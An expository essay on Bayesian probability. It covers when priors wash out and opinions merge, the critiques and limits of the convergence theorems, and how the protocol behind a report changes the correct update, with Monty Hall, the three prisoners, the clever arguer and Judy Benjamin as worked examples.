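Statisticians often describe opinions about a coin's bias x with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1−x)ᵇ⁻¹ for two positive numbers a and b. Its mean is a/(a+b). Beta(1,1) is Laplace's even spread, with a mean of 1/2. Beta(10,2) suits someone who expects mostly heads. The likelihood of h heads and t tails is xʰ(1−x)ᵗ, so multiplying the prior by the likelihood simply adds h to a and t to b. After n tosses with h heads,

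posterior mean = (a + h) / (a + b + n)

| Prior | Prior mean | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Beta(10,2) | 0.833 | 0.773 | 0.702 |
| Beta(1000,200) | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.773 |

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency of heads, and after n tosses the prior's weight is (a+b)/(a+b+n). For Beta(10,2), this is 12/22 after ten tosses but only 12/1,012 after a thousand, which is why the agents with Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,2) end up 0.002 apart. Beta(1000,200) has the same mean as Beta(10,2), but its a+b is a hundred times as large, so its weight takes a thousand tosses to fall to 12/22.

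A prior washes out when the agent's estimates approach the truth, even if they never equal it. Belot points out that Laplace's rule always gives a ratio of whole numbers, so an agent who uses it to estimate a coin's bias after each toss will never state an irrational bias exactly, though her estimates can come arbitrarily close.

### What the theorems prove

Let A be any proposition about an endless series of observations, and let Eₙ be what an agent has learned from the first n of them. If her prior is P, then

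P( P(A | Eₙ) approaches 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false ) = 1

In other words, she gives probability 1 to her posterior approaching the truth about A. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando credits the general form of this result to the mathematician Paul Lévy, who published it in 1937. In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved a version for statistical hypotheses, such as the possible biases of a coin. He showed that if different hypotheses give the data different probabilities, her prior gives a total probability of zero to the hypotheses under which her posterior might fail to gather around the true one.

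Part of the proof uses the fact that an agent's expected posterior equals her current probability. Suppose her probability for A could swing forever between values below 0.4 and values above 0.6. A trader could then buy a bet that pays $1 if A is true whenever her price fell below 40 cents, and sell it whenever her price rose above 60 cents. He would gain at least 20 cents on each swing and could lose at most 40 cents, on a last bet whose price never recovered. But the agent considers each trade fair, so she expects him to break even. She must therefore expect at most two swings on average, which means she gives probability zero to infinitely many. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, so she is certain that her probability will converge. Proving that it will converge to the truth also requires assuming that the observations together determine whether A is true.

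In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two agents, which is the main result on the merging of opinions. Write Pₙ and Qₙ for their posteriors after the same n observations, and d(Pₙ, Qₙ) for the largest difference between them on any proposition about the observations. If P and Q give probability zero to exactly the same propositions, then

P( d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0 ) = Q( d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0 ) = 1

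Both agents are certain that they will come to agree. Since d is the largest difference, they expect to agree on all such questions at once, including questions about the distant future. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved both kinds of result in 1982 for a formal language that combines arithmetic with terms for empirical facts. If any two possible worlds differ in something the agent will observe, she gives probability 1 to the claim that her posterior for each sentence will approach its truth value. Under the same condition, two agents who give probability zero to the same sentences are certain that their probabilities will merge.

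### What the agents must already share

Agreement about which propositions have probability zero is a stronger condition than it looks. An agent who spreads her probability evenly over a coin's possible biases assigns probability zero to the coin being exactly fair, so no number of shared tosses will bring her to agree with someone who is certain that it is fair.

Opinions can even move apart as data accumulate. Suppose a coin came from one of two workshops, and Ann and Ben each give both workshops a probability of 1/2. Ann is sure that coins from the north workshop land heads 70% of the time and those from the south 30%. Ben is sure of the reverse. After seven heads in ten tosses, Ann is 97% confident that the coin came from the north workshop, and Ben is 97% confident that it came from the south. More tosses drive them further apart, although they always make the same forecast for the next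 toss. Nielsen (2019), writing with Rush Stewart in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, argues that nothing justifies the assumption that people assign zero probability to the same events, either as a norm or as a description of people, and that even a mild relaxation of it lets opinions polarize on an infinite stream of shared evidence.

Suppose Ann and Ben are less dogmatic, and each gives a probability of 1% to the other's account of the workshops. They now agree on which hypotheses have probability zero, but after enough tosses with 70% heads, Ann will be 99% confident that the coin came from the north workshop and Ben 1%, and more tosses will not change this. The tosses are evidence about the coin's bias but not about which workshop makes which coins. Belot gives the example of an agent who tries to learn from tosses whether a coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. When two hypotheses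 give the same probability to everything the agent will ever observe, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in her prior. An inspector who opens only crates from the morning shift will never learn from them whether the afternoon shift is worse.

The usual proofs also rely on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. The ordinary betting argument for coherence supports this rule only for finite lists. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "all ravens are black" and 1/2 to there being a first exception somewhere, but zero to the first exception being any particular numbered raven. If additivity has to hold only for finite lists, she is coherent. But she gives zero probability to an exception among the first million ravens, or any other finite number, so her probability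 for the law stays at 1/2 however many black ravens she examines. Lin argues in the other direction, from the demand that her posterior approach the truth to the conclusion that the probabilities of the law and of all the numbered exceptions must add up to 1.

Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, prove that agents who give up countable additivity always keep some doubt of this kind. Even when the data fit a law, such an agent may never become nearly sure that they follow any law or, supposing they follow one, which law it is. But she will still grow confident about any finite stretch of the future. If she gives a law a positive probability, her prior probability that the first n observations all fit it falls as n grows, but never below the probability she gives the law, so it levels off. Her probability that the next thousand observations will also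 fit, given that the first n did, is therefore close to 1 for large n. The agent whose probability for the raven law stays at 1/2 is already certain that the next thousand ravens will be black.

Merging also requires both agents to receive the same infinite sequence of observations, so the theorems do not cover agents who stop collecting data or who notice different things in the same scene.

### Certain by her own lights

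In these theorems, "almost surely" means with probability 1 according to the agent's own prior. The philosopher John Earman complained of their "narcissistic character" for this reason. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers someone who is certain from the start that a coin lands heads a third of the time. The convergence theorem still holds for her, because she gives probability 1 to ending up with the truth, which she thinks she already has. If the coin is actually fair, no number of tosses will correct her.

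Nielsen proves, without the qualification "almost surely", that an agent's posteriors for all propositions settle if and only if the prior probability of her total evidence stays above some fixed positive number. Someone who thinks a coin is fair fails this condition if she keeps watching it being tossed, because any particular sequence of n tosses has a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. To guarantee that her posteriors settle whatever she learns, an agent would have to give every possibility at least some fixed minimum probability. If that minimum were 1/1,000, she could consider at most 1,000 possibilities. Nielsen expects most people to find this requirement unacceptable, and he suggests that Bayesians may have to give up the claim to objectivity instead.

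### Converging on something false

In practice the true hypothesis is often missing from the hypothesis space. Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens in such cases. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior gathers on the hypotheses that are closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts data from the true process. For a coin with true bias p and a hypothesis that its bias is q, the relative entropy is

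D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))

Suppose a coin's true probability of heads is 0.7 and an agent considers only 0.5 and 0.8. The relative entropy is about 0.082 for 0.5 and 0.028 for 0.8, so her posterior will concentrate on 0.8 as the tosses accumulate. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the likelihood ratio in favor of 0.8 is more than 10²³. If she began with even odds, she is now nearly certain of a false hypothesis. Anyone else who considers only these two values will come to agree with her, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

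If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers only biases of 1/4 and 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds of 3/4 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes the odds about 3¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of one bias or the other. As tossing continues, heads and tails will alternate in the lead endlessly, so the agent will keep moving from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

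An agent can also miss a truth that her prior did not seem to rule out. The statistician David Freedman studied this in the 1960s for repeated trials, such as rolls of a die, whose outcomes have fixed but unknown chances. With finitely many possible outcomes, an agent's beliefs will converge to the true chances with probability 1 (as measured by those chances, not by her prior) as long as she gave positive probability to every neighborhood of them. With infinitely many possible outcomes, this condition is not enough. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the first but leads the agent to the second when the first is true.

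The trouble comes from rare outcomes. A hypothesis about a die that is nearly right about all six faces predicts the rolls nearly as well as the truth does. But when there are infinitely many outcomes, a hypothesis can be nearly right about the thousand most common ones and still give almost no chance to others that occasionally happen. Its relative entropy may then be very large. If the agent assigns all the probability near the truth to hypotheses like this, a distant hypothesis that predicts the rare outcomes better can become more probable than they are. Belot reports Freedman's result that, in a topological sense, most priors for this problem fail under most hypotheses, although well-chosen priors succeed under all of them.

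In 1986, Freedman and Persi Diaconis found failures in a more ordinary problem, estimating a quantity from measurements whose errors have a symmetric distribution of otherwise unknown shape. With a standard kind of prior over the shapes, and certain true distributions of the errors, the posterior can gather around a wrong value, above or below the true one, as measurements accumulate.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

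Belot thinks the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. He imagines an agent who receives an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether the string has a property that no finite stretch can settle, such as being all 0s from some point on. He calls her open-minded about the property if, whatever digits she has received so far, some further digits would bring her probability that the string has the property to at least 1/2 and others would bring that probability below 1/2.

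Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to the string coming from a fair coin and 1/2 to its eventually being all zeros. Within the second possibility, she gives 1/2 to there being no 1 at all, 1/4 to the last 1 being in position 1, 1/8 to position 2 and so on, with random digits before it. If the latest 1 was in position k and m zeros have followed, her odds that the zeros will go on forever are about 2ᵐ⁻ᵏ. Each zero doubles the odds, so they are about even after k zeros. Now suppose the string has 1s in positions 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, with zeros everywhere else. Her probability that the zeros will go on forever reaches about 1/2 just before each new 1, then drops when the 1 appears. It should approach zero, since the string never becomes all zeros, but it keeps returning to about 1/2.

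Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many strings, and that an open-minded agent fails on "typical" ones. Typicality is a topological notion that can be explained with a game in which two players build a string by taking turns adding a block of digits of any finite length. A set of strings is typical if the player who moves second can always force the finished string into it. The second player can make an open-minded agent fail by adding, on every turn, digits that raise the agent's probability to 1/2 and then digits that lower it below 1/2. The agent nevertheless gives probability zero to the set of strings on which she fails.

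Belot acknowledges that no method, Bayesian or otherwise, handles all these strings. He objects that a Bayesian must be certain in advance that she won't meet one that defeats her. She can move some probability onto the strings that would mislead her, but others would then mislead her instead. He concludes that the theorems count against Bayesianism by "forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty". He adds that banning open-minded priors would not help much. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of snow each day, and it snows on exactly those days when she announced less than 1/2. Every Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to her forecasts being wrong in this way in the long run, yet on typical sequences they are.

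Much depends on whether topology should guide belief. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), by Jessi Cisewski and four co-authors, argues that Belot's standard defeats itself. In the game, the player who moves second can add a long run of 1s and then a much longer run of 0s on every turn, so in typical strings the frequency of 1s never settles. Someone guided by typicality would have to be certain that frequencies never settle, which is immodest. A closed-minded agent can also do well by this standard. If she is sure that the string comes from a fair coin, she gives probability zero to its eventually becoming all 0s, and she is right about typical strings. Zaffora Blando notes that no prior can be open-minded about every question, but she also shows that the problem does not arise for questions that a finite amount of data can settle. On those questions, anyone who gives positive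 probability to every finite string will reach the truth whatever string she receives.

Simon Huttegger also doubts that topology bears on rational belief. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), he argues that most of the worry goes away if we consider a large but finite number of observations. An agent can be modest about every stage she could actually reach, thinking it quite possible that she will still be badly wrong after a thousand digits, or after a million. The theorem implies only that this probability is as small as she likes if she plans for enough digits.

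Other replies change the theory. In *Bayesian humility* (2015), Elga drops countable additivity, which lets an agent coherently doubt that she will converge, and Nielsen and Stewart extend his approach in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the modest probabilities these philosophers propose can lead an agent to become certain of a false hypothesis. In *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision* (2015), Brian Weatherson argues that Belot's objection works against agents with a single prior but does not apply as straightforwardly to agents whose opinions are represented by a set of priors. For example, one prior may have to give probability zero to the string with 1s in positions 1, 3, 7 and 15, but another prior in the set can give it a positive probability, and so leave open the possibility that the first will mislead the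 agent. Huttegger accepts in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) that both changes avoid guaranteed convergence.

Huttegger's earlier reply seems the most useful for working scientists because they can accept it without changing anything. But it makes more depend on what happens in finite samples, where the theorems are least helpful.

### Finite samples

A skeptic who points out that nobody has infinite data is right in one respect. For any finite data set and any two hypotheses that both allow it, a suitable prior can make either one 99% probable after updating, while giving both positive probability beforehand. A convergence theorem by itself does not give a sample size at which this stops being possible.

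For a particular problem, though, we can often calculate one. In the coin example, the posterior mean can differ from the observed frequency by at most the prior's weight. An agent who starts from Beta(10,2) is therefore certain to have a posterior mean within 0.01 of that frequency after 1,188 tosses, whatever the results. For an agent who starts from Beta(1000,200), the same is certain after 118,800 tosses.

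Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage described a more general check in 1963. If the likelihood is concentrated on a small range of hypotheses, and the prior is fairly level across that range and not enormously higher elsewhere, the posterior will be close to the one a uniform prior would have given. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, most of the likelihood lies between biases of 0.67 and 0.73. Across that range, the density of Beta(10,2) changes by a factor of less than 2, and the density of Beta(1000,200) by a factor of nearly 10²⁰. A researcher can therefore tell, without collecting more data, that her tosses have outweighed Beta(10,2) but not Beta(1000,200).

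Data can bring two people's probabilities close together without changing the ratio between their odds. After four independent positive tests, the two doctors who started at 1% and 10% would be 99.91% and 99.99% sure of the disease. They agree for most purposes, but the first doctor thinks the chance that the patient is healthy is about one in 1,060, and the second thinks it is about one in 11,700. Their odds still differ by a factor of 11, as they did before the first test. If the treatment would be dangerous for a healthy patient, they could reasonably disagree about whether to order a fifth test.

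## Learning a fact and learning that one was shown it

So far, the agents have observed coins and ravens themselves. But people get much of their evidence from reports, and a person who reports something usually knows more than they pass on.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a coin that is equally likely to favor heads or tails and lands on its favored side two times in three. A man tosses it ten times in private and then says, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses landed heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three tosses however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If his rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have landed tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. If he had resolved to report those three tosses only when all ten together made it more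 than 98% probable that the coin favors heads, at least eight must have landed heads, and the odds are about 101 to 1.

He says the same true sentence in each case but follows a different protocol. A protocol is the rule, possibly random, that determines what an agent is shown in each possible state of the world.

### Monty Hall

The best-known puzzle about protocols comes from two letters that the biostatistician Steve Selvin published in 1975, and Marilyn vos Savant made it famous in a 1990 magazine column. One of three doors on a game show hides a car, and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2. Suppose the car was equally likely to be behind each door, and the host always opens an unpicked door that hides a goat.

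Most people answer that doors 1 and 2 are now equally probable. They have correctly conditionalized on "the car is not behind door 3". But the contestant has also learned that the host opened door 3, and he could not have opened just any door. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he had a choice. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when he has that choice. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, applies Bayes' theorem in its odds form. The prior odds for the three doors are 1 : 1 : 1, and the likelihoods of the host opening door 3 are q, 1 and 0. The posterior odds are therefore q : 1 : 0, and

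P(car behind door 1 | host opens door 3) = q / (1 + q)

The same reasoning gives (1 − q) / (2 − q) if he opens door 2.

| When the host has a choice, he | q | Door 1, after he opens door 3 | Door 1, after he opens door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never opens door 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| opens door 3 one time in four | 1/4 | 1/5 | 3/7 |
| tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| always opens door 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

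The popular answer of 1/2 is correct if the host always opens door 3 when he can. *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (2018) explains that such a host reveals only that door 3 hides a goat, whereas a host who opens it only when he has to also reveals where the car is.

The answer 1/2 cannot be correct for both of the doors the host might open, however he chooses between them. Before he opens one, the contestant gives door 1 a probability of 1/3, and her expected posterior must equal that. It does for every q in the table. If she plans to answer 1/2 whichever door he opens, she expects her probability to rise from 1/3 to 1/2 regardless, so she has no reason to wait for him.

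The host could also follow other rules. Yudkowsky points out that if the host would have opened door 3 whatever was behind it, a goat there leaves the other two doors equally probable. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the car, she should stay with door 1.

### Three prisoners and four runs

An older puzzle has the same structure. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and each is equally likely to be the survivor. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. He argues that he can't learn anything about his own chances from the answer, since at least one of b and c will die anyway. The jailer names b. Only a and c can now be the survivor, so a's chance of surviving seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But he would have reached the same conclusion if the jailer had named c.

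In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern resolve the puzzle by listing every possible course of events, including what the jailer says. They call each one a run. Let r be the probability that the jailer names b when both b and c will die.

| Survivor | Jailer names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | r/3 |
| a | c | (1 − r)/3 |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

If the jailer names b, only the first and last rows remain, and prisoner a survives with probability r/(1 + r). If the jailer tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, r is 1/2 and the probability is 1/3, as prisoner a first thought. If he names c only when he must, then hearing "c" means that b will survive and a will die.

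Grünwald and Halpern call the set of possible survivors the naive space and the set of runs the sophisticated space. Naive conditioning means updating in the naive space on the content of a report while ignoring the protocol that produced it. Ordinary conditionalization gives the right answer in the sophisticated space, so the puzzles are not an objection to the rule. They arise whether probabilities are regarded as degrees of belief or as frequencies. But the story specifies only the probabilities in the naive space and does not give a value for r.

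### Coarsening at random

Agents usually work in a naive space because it is smaller and they know its probabilities. In 1991, the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin published a condition under which this does no harm, which they called "coarsening at random". A report is coarse if it gives a set of possibilities instead of the exact one, as when someone sees a die land on 4 and says only that the number is even.

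Let U be a set of possible worlds, and let "hears U" be the event that the agent receives the report that the true world is in U. Assume that reports are always true. The theorem is that naive conditioning on U gives the right posterior for every world in U if and only if

P(hears U | w) is the same for every world w in U that has a positive prior.

The proof needs only Bayes' theorem. For any w in U,

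P(w | hears U) = P(hears U | w) × P(w) / P(hears U)

Since the agent never hears U when the true world lies outside it, P(hears U) is the sum of P(hears U | v) × P(v) over the worlds v in U. If P(hears U | v) has the same value k for all of them, this sum is k × P(U). The k then cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving P(w)/P(U), which is the naive answer P(w | U). Conversely, if the right posterior is P(w)/P(U) for every w in U, then the equation above gives P(hears U | w) = P(hears U)/P(U), which doesn't depend on w.

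In the prisoners' case, hearing "b will die" leaves a and c as possible survivors. The jailer is certain to say it if c is the survivor, so the condition requires that he also be certain to say it if a is the survivor. But by the same argument, he must be certain to say "c will die" if a is the survivor, and he cannot say both. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition fails whenever there are just two possible reports, both sometimes occur, and they overlap in a set whose probability is neither 0 nor 1. Naive conditioning is then wrong for at least one of the reports.

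### Disjoint answers and independent questions

If the possible reports are disjoint, they form an evidence partition. No world is compatible with more than one report, so the speaker never has a choice. The agent hears U with probability 1 in every world in U, so the condition holds whatever the probabilities are.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds for every probability distribution only when the possible reports do not overlap. Suppose two different reports do overlap. At least one of them, say U, is true in some world where the other is false. A speaker could report U in that world but give the other report whenever both are true. Hearing U would then reveal that the other report is false, and U would be more likely to be reported in some worlds where it is true than in others, which violates the condition.

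For some protocols, the condition can hold despite an overlap. Suppose a woman rolls a fair die out of sight, and her friend tosses a coin to decide whether to ask if the number is even or if it is above 3. The reports "even" and "above 3" overlap at 4 and 6. But if the answer is "even", the probability of hearing it was 1/2 for each of 2, 4 and 6, because the coin toss was independent of the die. Naive conditioning therefore correctly gives each number a probability of 1/3. More generally, if someone chooses a question independently of the true answer, the probability of hearing U is the probability of choosing a question to which U is the answer, which is the same for every world in U.

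Now suppose nobody asks the woman a question, and she looks at the die and decides what to say. She says "above 3" whenever that is true, and otherwise says "even" or "odd". If she says "even", the number must be 2.

The condition can also hold without a list of independent questions. A game show host might open a door before the contestant has picked one, choosing at random between the two that hide goats. If he opens door 3, the car is behind door 1 or door 2, and in either case the probability that he would open door 3 was 1/2. The two closed doors are therefore equally likely to hide the car. Grünwald and Halpern show how to produce this protocol with questions if the questioner may discard some answers. He picks a door at random, asks whether it hides the car, and starts again if the answer is yes. Their general procedure can generate every protocol that satisfies the condition, provided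 that the overall probability of discarding an answer is the same in every world.

One cannot tell from the reports alone whether the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 theorem that, with finitely many possible reports, any frequencies of reports are consistent with the condition. Suppose a viewer watches many episodes of the original show, in which the contestant always picks door 1, without ever learning where the car was. She sees the host open door 3 in 60% of them and door 2 in 40%. She would see the same frequencies if the car were behind door 2 in 60% of episodes, door 3 in 40% and never behind door 1, in which case naive conditioning would be right. She can reject this explanation only because she has some other reason to believe that the car is sometimes behind door 1. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they assume that data are missing from a sample at random.

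### The clever arguer

Many speakers mention only the facts that favor their side. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* describes a "clever arguer" who has to persuade people that a diamond is in box B rather than box A. He writes that conclusion at the bottom of a page before collecting the evidence to put above it. Everything he says must be true, but he can leave out facts he knows. He points out, for example, that box B has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps.

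Yudkowsky himself raises an objection to discounting what the arguer says. The stamp is there, and blue stamps are correlated with diamonds. The arguer's motives don't change either fact, so a Bayesian has to count the stamp as evidence. But if she takes every sign he mentions at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything.

We can model this on the coin with ten tosses. Suppose there are ten signs, each of which independently favors B with probability 2/3 if the diamond is in B and 1/3 if it is in A. The arguer mentions every sign that favors B, in random order, and none of the others. A listener who knows he does this starts out 50% confident that the diamond is in B.

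| Signs mentioned so far | Probability of B, taking the signs at face value | Probability of B while he may still continue | Probability of B if he stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 59% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 81% | 50% |
| 7 | 99% | 97% | 94% |

While the arguer is still talking, the listener knows only that at least the signs he has listed favor B. When he stops, she learns that all the others favor A. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that she should lower her probability for B as soon as the arguer begins. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that it should rise from 50% with each point and drop suddenly when the arguer says "Therefore". Another reader supported him with the case of an arguer who is struck by lightning just after he announces his conclusion. The listener should then stay close to 50%, because she has learned almost nothing about how many signs he had.

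So the objection is right that every true report counts. In this model, each sign raises the listener's probability for B when she hears it, and she never has to ignore the stamp. Her probability falls because she also counts his silence about the remaining signs. A listener who takes the signs at face value ignores that silence, so her probability for B can only rise or stay the same, whichever box the diamond is in. If it is in box A, three or four of the ten signs will typically favor B, and she will end up about 90% sure that it is in B.

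Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. If the listener already knows that the other seven signs favor A, three true reports in favor of B should multiply her odds of B by 8, just as if she had inspected those signs herself, because she has already counted the evidence that the arguer left out. Courts use a related remedy by hearing both sides, since each has a motive to present what the other omits. In the two-box example, two opposed arguers would together reveal all ten signs. Yudkowsky doubts that this works as well for questions with many possible answers, where the true one may have no advocate.

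### Does the requirement of total evidence help?

Philosophers had a principle for such cases long before these puzzles became popular. In 1950 Carnap stated a requirement of total evidence, under which anyone who applies inductive logic to her own situation must use all the relevant evidence available to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he placed the requirement in the methodology of induction, not in inductive logic. The logic gives the degree to which some evidence supports a hypothesis but does not determine which evidence a person ought to use.

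The requirement explains what is wrong with naive conditioning. The contestant knows the car is not behind door 3, but she also knows the host opened that door, and the second fact entails the first. The listener knows box B has a blue stamp and also that the arguer chose to mention it. In each case the total evidence includes the report and what the agent knows about how the report was produced.

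The contestant still has to find the likelihoods, however. If she conditionalizes on "the host opened door 3", she gets q/(1 + q) and needs a value for q. Her total evidence doesn't include one if she doesn't know the host's habits.

She can give q a prior of its own. For a single show, only the mean of that prior matters, because it is the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. If she has no reason to think he prefers one door to the other, her prior should be symmetric, so its mean is 1/2 and the car is behind door 1 with probability 1/3. Averaging q/(1 + q) over the original prior would be a mistake, because it ignores that the open door is also evidence about the host. With a uniform prior, it gives about 0.31. Gill reports that a widely cited 1991 paper by J. P. Morgan and three colleagues contains a mistake about this kind of prior, which went unnoticed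 for almost twenty years until two Wikipedia editors found it.

Gill is suspicious of the symmetric prior itself. He thinks textbook authors assume a host who chooses at random because they want to set an exercise in conditional probability and could not do so otherwise. Someone who doesn't know the host's habits has a reason to treat the doors alike if she takes probabilities to express her own information. If she takes them to be frequencies, she has a reason to say that she doesn't know the answer.

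The symmetry also makes Monty Hall an unusually easy case. Suppose the clever arguer mentions three signs and stops, and the listener doesn't know how many he examined. If he examined only three, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of box B, but if he examined ten, they are 16 to 1 against it. Suppose she is sure he examined either three or ten. If her prior probability for three is 90%, her posterior for box B is 82%. With a prior of 50%, her posterior is 51%, and with a prior of 10%, it is 16%. In each case she accepts the same three facts and follows Carnap's requirement.

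### Judy Benjamin

Sometimes an agent can't list the possible reports until she receives one. Bas van Fraassen devised an example in 1981 based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's platoon gets lost in a war game. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas: Blue Headquarters Company, Blue Second Company, Red Headquarters Company or Red Second Company. Before her radio fails, her own headquarters, on the Blue side, tells her that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

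Van Fraassen found that audiences overwhelmingly answered that the probability that she is in Blue territory stays at 1/2, because the message is about where in Red territory she would be. On this answer, the probabilities of the two parts of Red territory become 3/8 and 1/8.

A popular general method gives a different answer. It changes the old probabilities as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy, while satisfying the 3-to-1 constraint. This raises the probability of Blue territory to about 53%. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, find this odd because the probability rises for any odds other than even ones. If Judy knew beforehand that she would hear some uneven odds, it seems that she should already have become more confident of being in Blue territory.

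The intuitive answer has a difficulty too. Suppose headquarters had said that, if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters Company area. This seems equivalent to saying that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditionalizing on that removes one of four equally probable areas and raises the probability that she is in Blue territory to 2/3. Van Fraassen concluded that the intuitive answer must be wrong.

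Grove and Halpern defend it by interpreting what Judy learned as a true statement about what headquarters believes. They build a larger space containing every way headquarters might divide its confidence among the four areas, and give Judy a uniform prior over the three numbers needed to describe such a division. They also assume that headquarters would always have sent a message of this form, stating whatever odds it believed, and that Judy's own probability for each area is the average of the probabilities she thinks headquarters might have. In this space, headquarters' odds within Red territory are independent of its probability for Blue territory. Learning the odds therefore leaves her probability for Blue at 1/2, even when headquarters is practically certain where in Red territory she would be.

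If headquarters had instead known exactly where she was, and its protocol was to say whether she was in the Red Second Company area, then "no" would have made Blue territory 2/3 probable. If it quoted uneven odds only after a scout had seen her platoon in Red territory, then hearing those odds would mean that she was almost certainly there. The two-thirds answer and the intuitive one are each correct for some protocol, but the story does not specify which protocol headquarters used.

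Grove and Halpern admit that their assumptions are strong. In particular, there is no unique even prior over what headquarters might believe, for the same reason that there is none over the sizes of cubes. They also note that the broken radio could matter, because if Judy expected headquarters to send the most important information first, its decision to begin with these odds is evidence about what else it knew.

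Grünwald and Halpern remark that, before calling headquarters, Judy would almost certainly have had no sophisticated space in mind, and could not have known what form it would have to take. She therefore has to decide how likely she was to hear the message after she has already heard it. This is as hard as assigning a prior to a hypothesis that one thought of only after seeing the data.

### Updating when the protocol is unknown

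An agent can try to find an answer that works reasonably well under every protocol, which is the approach of *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015). In its example, someone rolls a fair die and truthfully says that the number is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. His only other option was to say that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. Naive conditioning gives each of the first four numbers a probability of 1/4. But if he tosses a coin to choose what to say when the number is 3 or 4, then in 6,000 rolls he will report the first set about 3,000 times, and the number will be 3 in about 500 of those cases. The correct probabilities are then 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

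Van Ommen and colleagues recommend the same probabilities to a listener who has no idea how the speaker chooses. They imagine a game in which a quizmaster picks the protocol that makes the listener's average penalty as large as possible, and she picks the predictions that keep that maximum as small as possible. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true number. Her best strategy gives each number the same probability after every report compatible with it. Here she gives 3 a probability of 1/6 whichever set she hears, so the speaker gains nothing by choosing one set over the other. With natural logarithms, this robust listener's average penalty is about 1.33 under any protocol, and the naive listener's is always ln 4, or about 1.39. The naive listener does worse on average even against a speaker who always reports the first set when he can,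 because she then gives 5 and 6 too little probability.

In the Monty Hall problem, the robust answer is 1/3 for the door the contestant picked and 2/3 for the other closed door. In problems where the possible reports form a partition, the robust answer is the same as the one from naive conditioning.

For some sets of reports, the method's answer depends on how one penalizes errors. Suppose there are four doors, with prior probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the host leaves closed either doors 1 and 2 or doors 2, 3 and 4. If he leaves doors 1 and 2 closed, the logarithmic penalty gives door 2 a probability of 1/3, while a common alternative based on squared errors gives it about 0.38. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that when every report leaves just two possibilities, or when every report rules out just one, all penalties that treat outcomes alike and meet some mild technical conditions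 give the same answer. But even then the listener needs to know which reports were possible, and Judy Benjamin doesn't know this.

Speakers also rarely try to be as uninformative as they can. A newspaper wants to sell copies and a company wants to look successful, as van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge. They add that one can interpret their results as recommending a particular prior over protocols, which in Monty Hall makes the host equally likely to open either door. On this interpretation, their method still uses a prior over protocols and chooses it by considering the worst case.

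Another option is to allow every possible protocol and accept a range of posteriors. After the host opens door 3, the contestant's probability for door 1 is then anything from 0 to 1/2. That range is enough for her decision, because switching is at least as good as staying for every q. A listener who allows that the clever arguer may have examined either three signs or ten would have a range from 6% to 89%, and could not decide how much to pay for box B.

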